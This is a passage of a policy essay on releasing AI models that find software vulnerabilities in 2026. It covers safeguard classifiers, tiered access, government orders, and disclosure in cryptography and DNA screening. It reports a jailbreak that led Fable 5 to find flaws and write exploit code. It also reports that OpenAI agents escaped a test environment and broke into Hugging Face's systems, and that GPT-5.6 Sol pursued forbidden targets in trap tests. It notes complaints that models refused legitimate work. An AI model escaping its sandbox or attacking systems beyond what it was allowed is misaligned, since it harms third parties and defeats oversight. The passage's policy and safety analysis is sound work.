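The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch a conversation for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In its tests of hacking tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses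 the safeguards for a range of harmful tasks, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short first attempt.

This is a fine-grained form of structured access, because Anthropic restricted particular requests instead of the whole model. The public got a model that could write software for days at a time but would pass most vulnerability work to its predecessor. If the classifiers work, such a release leads to few additional findings, so there is less reason to wait for maintainers to catch up. But a volunteer who wants to check their own code with Fable 5 faces the same classifiers as a criminal, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests.

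Anthropic planned to widen access to Mythos 5, the version that bears on remediation capacity, by continuing to add partners and letting security organisations apply. It also charged less for Mythos 5 than for Mythos Preview. The price per million tokens (short pieces of text) fell from $25 to $10 for input and from $125 to $50 for output, so the same budget bought two and a half times as much scanning. A lab could use price to control how fast findings arrive, but Anthropic presented the cut as a way to bring AI to more users.

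The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. The government issued the order because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

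In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June, Anthropic (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

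Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, but foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer. They could presumably still use Mythos Preview, since the order covered only the two new versions. The dispute was about how well the safeguards worked. Neither the government's concern, as Anthropic described it, nor Anthropic's reply depended on whether anyone had patched the flaws that models of this class had already found.

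### OpenAI's tiers and the release of Astra

OpenAI relied earlier and more heavily on checking who its users are. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began as a small pilot, and in the spring of 2026 the company opened it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described this as a bet that identity checks, tiered access and usage logs would deter misuse better than a model that refuses to discuss exploits.

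By May OpenAI had separate access tiers for different kinds of work. Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 to review code, triage vulnerabilities and validate patches, while the less restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber was for specialists running authorised attacks to test systems, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*. These tiers partly follow the stages of remediation. The first could add to repair capacity by encouraging triage and patch validation, while the second mainly produces findings. But OpenAI assigned the tiers by how dangerous the work was and how well it knew the user, not by how many repairs were outstanding.

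In August OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for its next model, Astra. The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI delayed the release. In the meantime it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, because many of them were complaining that AI models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

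OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and said the company had used the delay to train the model to refuse more harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch those that Astra did not refuse.

OpenAI had also worked on the risk that a model attacks someone without being asked. During an internal test earlier in the year, its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tested models with traps that imitated this situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued the forbidden targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra did so in none.

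OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for defenders, and planned to give it to paying users within days. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work at first, and members of a tier called Daybreak Blue would follow. In November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research, as Riley reported.

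GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, and this time subscribers and developers got the general model on the same day (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Two weeks later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supported the Critical rating for both models. Each broke into a simulated, well-protected company network in every run it completed, although the designers had not planted a way in. AISI had switched off the safeguards, so the test measured what an attacker would gain by getting past them, not what a subscriber can do. OpenAI no longer staggered access to the general model, but only vetted users could have it without most of the cyber restrictions.

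### Government access before release

The US government also wanted early access to powerful models. It postponed an executive order on this in late May, then issued it as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the order, agencies must develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the section that sets out these terms cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

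An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The difference matters if officials use the time to get flaws fixed. Suppose the government finds a flaw on the first day, the maintainers release a fix in 13 days, as wolfSSL did, and operators take 43 days to install it fully, the median Verizon measured. The repair would take 56 days, which fits into 90 days but not 30, and 14 days would barely be enough to release the fix. More time passes between the trusted partners' access and a public release, but the government's period also delays the partners, who are best placed to repair their own software.

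The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join, to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and decide which patches to distribute first. It might be able to measure the backlog across many projects, but it has no say in when a lab may widen access, and the 30 days end regardless of how many patches are waiting.

The government went beyond the voluntary arrangement. Ten days after the order, it imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In return for a more predictable process, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to its models and their safeguards, and agreed to take part in the clearinghouse.

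### Whether any release waited for repairs

The labs explained most of these decisions in public, so their reasons can be compared:

| Date in 2026 | Model | First users | What the lab required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners and over 40 other organisations | Strong safeguards before models of this class go to the public |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | Classifiers robust enough to prevent misuse |
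| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing users of Mythos Preview | Vetted users, with the US government consulted on expansion |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak organisations, then paying users | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |

None of these conditions refers to the number of flaws that maintainers had fixed. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had sent them, or 14 percent, and that it had 827 more confirmed serious flaws to report. It made Fable 5 generally available 18 days later. At the average rates from May to November, maintainers would have patched about 58 more findings of all severities in that time, while Anthropic would have sent them nearly 400 new ones. About 92 percent of its reports would then have been open on the day of release.

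In a smaller example, OpenAI was testing Astra on past flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages, when the model found two unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. OpenAI was still reporting these flaws to the maintainers on 1 September. It started to release the model two days later, when the flaws were still open unless the maintainers had fixed them extraordinarily quickly.

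The labs gave remediation some attention. Anthropic had promised to pace its reports to what maintainers could absorb, and in June it planned to shift its support towards patching. Its safeguards condition is also a partial substitute for a repair condition, because a public model whose safeguards block vulnerability work adds little to anyone's backlog. That doesn't hold when the safeguards fail, or for the versions without them. Anthropic widened access to those versions in June and again in October, when it let more security professionals apply and moved Glasswing members into a tier called Specialized Access. The backlog on its dashboard grew over the same months.

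The labs' written safety rules leave the same gap. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The definition of Critical depends indirectly on defenders, since it refers to "hardened real-world critical systems". If those systems became much harder to break into, the same model might no longer qualify. But OpenAI uses the rating to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and it released Astra with the rating in place.

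The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability that needed further study. It said the company would consider tiered access or phased deployment but didn't specify what would end a phase. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are manageable, before the release of a model that has reached certain dangerous abilities. A developer could include evidence about patches in a safety case or rely entirely on safeguards.

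The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI could delay a release to allow time for repairs to vulnerable software. It has the authority to halt a release until the company reduces a risk, and that description doesn't limit the risk to faults in the model. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes its chair, Zico Kolter, testifying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models".

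OpenAI has come closest to endorsing pacing in a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The paper describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage, and calls for them to find and fix weaknesses "before cyber offensive capabilities become widely available". This is Toner's argument applied to software flaws. The paper presents fixing weaknesses in time as a policy goal for governments and the industry, and OpenAI has not made it a test that its own models must pass before release.

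## Two cases beyond software bugs: cryptography and DNA screening

In two other fields, people who used AI to find a weakness had to decide how long to keep it secret while others fixed it. In cryptography, a fix can require replacing an algorithm in nearly every connected device, which takes years. In DNA screening, a few software makers mostly fixed one weakness in ten months.

### Why replacing an algorithm takes years

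When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first agree on a secret key, even though someone may be listening. They can do this because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest methods, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Many newer systems rely on a problem involving elliptic curves instead. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum algorithms, that use other kinds of mathematics.

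The wolfSSL flaw was a mistake in one library, so its developers could fix it without anyone else rewriting their code. A weakness in an algorithm itself affects every program that uses it, even those that use it correctly. Both ends of a connection must support the replacement before they can use it, and some devices have the old algorithm built into their hardware. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to finish the switch by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

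Flaws are much easier to deal with in an algorithm that nobody uses yet. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. Anthropic had coordinated the disclosure with HAWK's developers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). The developers soon withdrew the scheme, and nothing else needed fixing because no product depended on it.

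### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a collection of results on lattices, which underlie NIST's main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and those used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Someone who knows the secret key can easily tell which grid point is closest to a given position, but an attacker without the key can't. The standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient.

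The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that attacks this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, gives its running time as roughly:

n^(p(k) · log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and p(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, the time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning it grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512. Making the components larger would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

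The new attack doesn't help anyone break the present standards. NIST's ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, keep n at 256 and add security by increasing k, which makes the attack slower. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations (2^1000 has 302 digits). Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far beyond practical reach. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

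Anthropic shared the results with several CIRG members on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also with the US government. It then published them so that others could examine them. Nobody had to install a fix first, because there was no practical attack to defend against. The panel expected the attack to improve soon but couldn't say whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break. It advised choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining algorithms based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace an algorithm quickly. Publication gives operators a chance to make these changes before an emergency.

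Publication also carried the risk that organisations hearing of an attack on the new algorithms would postpone switching from the old ones, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. CIRG warned against this. On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's research and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to aggressively speed up their planned switch.

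### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December, between these two statements, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly disclosed that American AI companies had reported other discoveries, which affected "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to accelerate their move to post-quantum algorithms at once.

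Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research, which concerned different algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't identify the affected algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

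Three days after the American announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have not named the algorithms.

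The companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the decision was at least partly shared. Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government rightly gets to decide "who sees what when" in such work, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported.

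Outsiders started guessing immediately. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, without saying that any of them had been broken. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from that list that the discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Schneier wrote that a reliable source told him one of these curves, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can attack it in practice. Neither account is confirmed. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects these and other clues and argues that the lack of solid information is causing panic. He thinks a hurried switch would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems.

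Still, secrecy is less of an obstacle to repair here than with a software flaw, because a software patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Post-quantum algorithms are already public, and operators can install them without learning anything about the new discovery. By October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had already set out for NIST which standards are vulnerable to quantum computers and which should replace them. But operators lack the information to decide which systems to change first.

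### Did publication depend on the switch?

Neither the companies nor the government publicly made publication of the details conditional on readiness to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI came closest when they said they test their models for such abilities before release because finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". That is a reason to search early and warn people, and it probably also influenced the decision to withhold the methods. But the companies gave no date or level of adoption at which they would publish. They did move up the target for switching their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

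The warning seems to have sped up repairs elsewhere too. Geo News reported that Google and Mozilla accelerated their moves to stronger encryption. According to Soghoian, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards. The British centre, however, kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

Keeping the details secret until the switch ends would be hard mainly because the switch takes so long. One of Geo News' anonymous sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. When the NSA issued its warning, the end of 2030 was about 49 months away, more than sixteen times as long as that gap. The 90-day estimate is rough, and a model that is similar overall may not find the same mathematics. But even if the true lead were a year, others would have about three years to find the weakness before that deadline.

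Switching to a new encryption algorithm can't protect messages recorded before the switch. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a spy agency recorded a message in 2026, the sender switched algorithms in 2028, and a lab published a practical attack on the old algorithm in 2031. The agency could then read the message. Keeping an attack on encryption secret may therefore remain valuable until the recorded messages no longer matter, which could take decades for medical or diplomatic records. Signatures are easier to protect, because a forged signature is useless once devices refuse the old algorithm.

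The government has also gone beyond holding back findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two sources cited by Geo News. Anthropic paused its work in October but still published the lattice results in November. The NSA is also considering rules that would require researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at important findings. OpenAI and Anthropic separately said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

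Of the measures taken in 2026, this pause comes closest to pacing a capability, since it limits the search itself. It has no announced end. Soghoian objects that foreign companies will do the research anyway, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The pause could also slow the repair. CIRG had asked labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each, to help people choose replacements that last, and labs that have stopped looking will have less to share. But each new attack a lab finds is something a spy might steal, and the labs have already found enough to justify the switch to replacements. The pause therefore makes some sense as a short measure while the government decides how to handle such findings, but much less if it lasts until 2030.

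### Repairing the software that screens DNA orders

The second case began at Microsoft in October 2023. Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. Many of these companies use software to screen orders for known dangers, such as the gene for a toxin. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues tested whether this software could detect dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025).

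The researchers used openly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. Performance varied widely, and one program missed most of the variants. Nobody made the proteins, so the researchers could only predict which variants would still work.

They treated the result much as security researchers treat a zero-day. For about ten months they worked confidentially on a fix with the software makers, DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists, several of whom became co-authors. The makers of three of the four programs updated them, and the updated programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the variants judged most likely to keep their harmful function. *Science* published the study in October 2025, two years after the work began.

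The updated programs still missed about 3 percent of the most worrying variants, and a larger share of those that seemed less likely to work. Missing a harmless protein does no damage, and flagging it would delay a legitimate order, but predictions about which variants are harmless could be wrong. Adam Clore, a co-author at the DNA supplier Integrated DNA Technologies, called the repair incomplete and expected more testing. Better design tools may well produce variants that the updated programs miss.

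The authors left the most sensitive data and methods out of the article and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, to look after. Researchers who want access must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it could be. The repair made it reasonable to disclose the weakness, but not the sequences, which could still help someone order dangerous DNA from a supplier with old screening software or none.

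The AI design tools in this case were already openly available, so the researchers could delay only the news that the tools defeated screening. Anyone with the same idea and the skill to pursue it could have run a similar test during those ten months. The researchers presumably relied on there being few such people.

### When waiting has a natural end

The PHP flaws make a useful comparison, because their developers also kept them secret until a repair was ready.

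| | PHP flaws | Cryptography in use | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | PHP's developers, close to 100 vendors, then operators | Makers and operators of nearly all connected systems | Makers of four programs, then DNA suppliers |
| Does a fix exist? | Yes, after ten weeks of work | Yes, and it was public before the discovery | Mostly; about 3 percent of the likeliest threats still escaped |
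| How long does it take? | 71 days to release, longer to install | Years, with US deadlines from 2030 to 2035 | About ten months to update the software |
| Can anyone see when it is done? | The release is public; installation is only partly visible | Only in part | Makers can repeat the test; use by suppliers is harder to check |

The number of people who must act matters most because it affects both how long the wait is and how likely a leak is. Wittmann and colleagues could bring the makers of four programs into one confidential project, but no one could do that with everyone who uses elliptic curves. A public call to switch algorithms is itself a hint that something is wrong with the old ones.

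It is also much easier to tell when a small group has finished a fix. The DNA researchers could run the same variants through the updated software and compare the results. In cryptography, outsiders can measure some of the progress. For example, Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of UK internet traffic. But that figure leaves out old messages that someone has recorded, and outsiders can probably learn little from it about factory equipment or a bank's internal network. A server that supports the new algorithm may also still accept the old one from older devices.

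Waiting therefore has a natural end when a known group can finish a defined repair before attackers are likely to find the weakness, and someone can check that the repair is finished. The DNA case came close to meeting these conditions, although its end point was a good detection rate rather than a complete repair, and the most dangerous data stayed restricted. An announcement about cryptography could wait for a smaller milestone, such as the main browsers and cloud services switching, but waiting for everyone to switch would take years, with no clear way to tell when to stop.

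No single repair makes a vulnerability-finding model safe to release, so such a model meets these conditions only if its developer first chooses a limited set of repairs. For example, the maintainers of 50 named programs could fix the serious flaws that the model finds in the current versions, and outsiders could check the new releases.

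## The argument for pacing release, premise by premise

A lab needs to choose a set of repairs to wait for only if waiting does more good than harm. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Wide release of a vulnerability-finding model would produce valid findings faster than people can fix them.
2. Flaws that are easy to find and still unfixed raise the harm to be expected from attacks.
3. Delay keeps the capability from attackers for a useful time.
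4. Defenders use that time to reduce what attackers can reach.
5. The delay costs less than it gains.

Anthropic relied on versions of most of these premises when it restricted Mythos Preview, although it never delayed a release until repairs were made. The evidence is better for some than for others.

### Would findings outrun repairs?

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard is the best support for premise 1. Between May and November, Anthropic reported flaws more than six times as fast as maintainers patched them, even though it tried to pace its reports. After a wide release, thousands of people could send reports with nobody setting the pace. Other labs are already adding to the backlog. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

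Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. If he is right, releasing it would add little, because people already have equally good tools. curl's experience supports him, since most of the many reports it received came from people who didn't have Mythos.

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. But those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, so Schneier could still be right about finding flaws. Mozilla's results are better evidence against him. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may also have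 searched harder the second time.

Any lead Mythos Preview had in finding flaws was gone by August, when GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, the test of vulnerability finding, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5 and 83.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for these models as a class, at least where outsiders send reports to volunteers. It is weaker for a single release, because a lab that releases a strong model after others have adds fewer findings that nobody else would have made.

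### Does an easily found flaw do more harm?

A flaw can sit in a program for twenty years and harm nobody. The harm to expect from it is a product:

expected harm = P(find) × P(exploit) × P(reach) × damage

P(find) is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, P(exploit) is the chance that the attacker can write a working exploit for it, and P(reach) is the chance that the exploit reaches a system without the fix. Suppose these are 1, 20 and 50 percent, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $1,000. If a new model raises the chance of finding the flaw to 10 percent and the chance of exploiting it to 40 percent, the expected harm from the same flaw rises to $20,000.

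In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how far an unsophisticated attacker could get with GLM-5.3. They gave the model only what was public when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It attacked all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each version cost about $1,000 to attack, after the researchers had spent over $100,000 on setup and testing. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

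The fixes alone were not enough to let the model read files in the most recent versions of Firefox, because other protections still blocked it. The model then found a second, unpublished flaw and combined it with the first. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on 27 October. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed, so an easily found flaw may do little harm in a program with strong protections around it.

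Attackers have been slower than the experiments suggest they could be. In June, a security researcher told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits used in real attacks weren't very good, and that criminals' skill in using AI had not caught up with their ambitions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). By VulnCheck's count, attackers are known to have exploited only about 1.4 percent of published flaws. Most of what Anthropic's scanner found in curl had no effect on security.

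Premise 2 is therefore true only for a minority of findings. A thousand trivial bugs may add less expected harm than one flaw that lets a stranger take over a server. This weakens any argument that treats the size of the backlog as a measure of danger. The premise still largely holds for serious flaws, since criminals can learn to use these models better, and GLM-5.3 needed little expert help to attack Firefox.

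### How long a restricted model stays ahead

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, or weights, and run it beyond the developer's control. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks after the announcement.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's tests on flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Lbath and colleagues report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American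 models. In July, CAISI (2026) had found the same gap for the previous version, GLM-5.2, whose cyber abilities were similar to Claude Opus 4.6's.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives a wider range for the gap. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from these results whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out in August.

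In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Who measured | Model | What was compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Exploits for browser engines | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber abilities | 4 |
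| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Several | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 |

The gap depends on the ability tested. According to Baptista and Chen (2026), GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws about two months after Anthropic launched that model, but scored 54.4 percent to Mythos 5's 78.0 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. GLM-5.3 also has trouble with long attacks, completing only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, though this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

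Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of general abilities, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If the same is true of cyber tests, the lag could be about a year rather than Barry's six to seven months. Some open models are also further behind than GLM-5.3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which another Chinese company released in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

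But an attacker doesn't need the best model. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Chrome's developers confirmed vulnerabilities found by an AI agent running on an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. Anthropic said in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. So restricting Mythos Preview did little to stop attackers from finding ordinary flaws. It mainly kept them from turning flaws into exploits cheaply and reliably, and four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of how long it delayed that ability.

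That is long enough to be useful. Attackers may also need some months to learn to use a new open model, which would add to the time. But Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting frontier models delays the spread of these abilities "by months only", and AISI's figures suggest the delay is getting shorter.

### What defenders can repair in four months

In May, Anthropic argued that Glasswing gave the most important defenders an advantage over attackers. Schneier answered in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that outsiders couldn't tell why because Anthropic published so few details. Anthropic had said that most reports were still well within the 90-day deadline, that its count missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The deadline explains much less of the low patch rate now, and by November maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the reported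 flaws.

The dashboard's figures suggest that at 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would fix about 390 of the 4,458 reported flaws open in November, or 9 percent, during a four-month hold (about 122 days). In seven months, they would fix about 680, or 15 percent. If operators take another 43 days to install each patch everywhere, only patches released in the first 79 days of a four-month hold would be fully installed by its end, covering about 250 flaws, or under 6 percent.

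New reports would meanwhile arrive at about 21 a day, so the backlog would grow by about 2,200 reports over the four months. This is less bad than it sounds, because the reported flaws were already in the code, and reporting them privately doesn't make them easier to attack unless the reports leak. Maintainers protect users by removing dangerous flaws, and they can remove more of them by working faster or choosing better which flaws to fix.

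Anthropic estimated in May that 530 of its 1,596 reports, about a third, were high or critical severity. If that share still holds, about 1,480 of the open reports are that severe. The table shows what maintainers could finish in 122 days under different assumptions. The "most dangerous tenth" is an invented example.

| Patches a day | Order of work | Flaws fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Any | 390 | 9% of all open reports |
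| 6.4 | Any | 780 | 18% of all open reports |
| 10 | Any | 1,220 | 27% of all open reports |
| 37 | Any | 4,458 | All open reports |
| 3.2 | Serious flaws first | 390 | 26% of the serious flaws |
| 3.2 | Most dangerous tenth first | 390 | 87% of that tenth |

Maintainers can thus make up for a low rate of repair by choosing well which flaws to fix first. If attackers would exploit only 1.4 percent of the 4,458 flaws, maintainers could fix all of those, about 62, in three weeks, but they don't know which ones they are. Existing ratings seem to be a poor guide, since Mythos Preview succeeded with Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Maintainers could instead test whether a current model can write an exploit for a flaw, which is one reason to give them access to such a model during the wait.

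Several kinds of evidence suggest that the rate can rise too. Anthropic reported that in the three weeks after it launched its scanning product, Claude Security, companies used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, or thirty times the rate on the dashboard. These companies were faster mainly because they were fixing their own code with paid staff. At that rate, maintainers would clear the backlog in about 45 days, but volunteers can't work like a company's security team unless someone gives them the time.

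AI models can also write the fixes, but withholding the best model would probably not slow that work much. Lbath and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, fixed 80 percent of the real flaws in one benchmark, compared with 81 to 84 percent for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also cite a programme in which maintainers accepted 69 percent of the AI-written patches. Maintainers still have to review the patches, as radare2's maintainer found, so a weaker model with more paid hours of review could do more for repair than a stronger model alone.

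Some measures protect against flaws that nobody has found, so a count of patches understates what defenders could achieve in four months. Anthropic recommends that operators require a second proof of identity at login, tighten default settings and keep better logs, because none of these steps depends on a particular patch arriving in time. Programmers can also remove code that attackers could reach and users don't need. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which tailoring the Linux kernel to its use removed 50 to 85 percent of the code exposed to attack.

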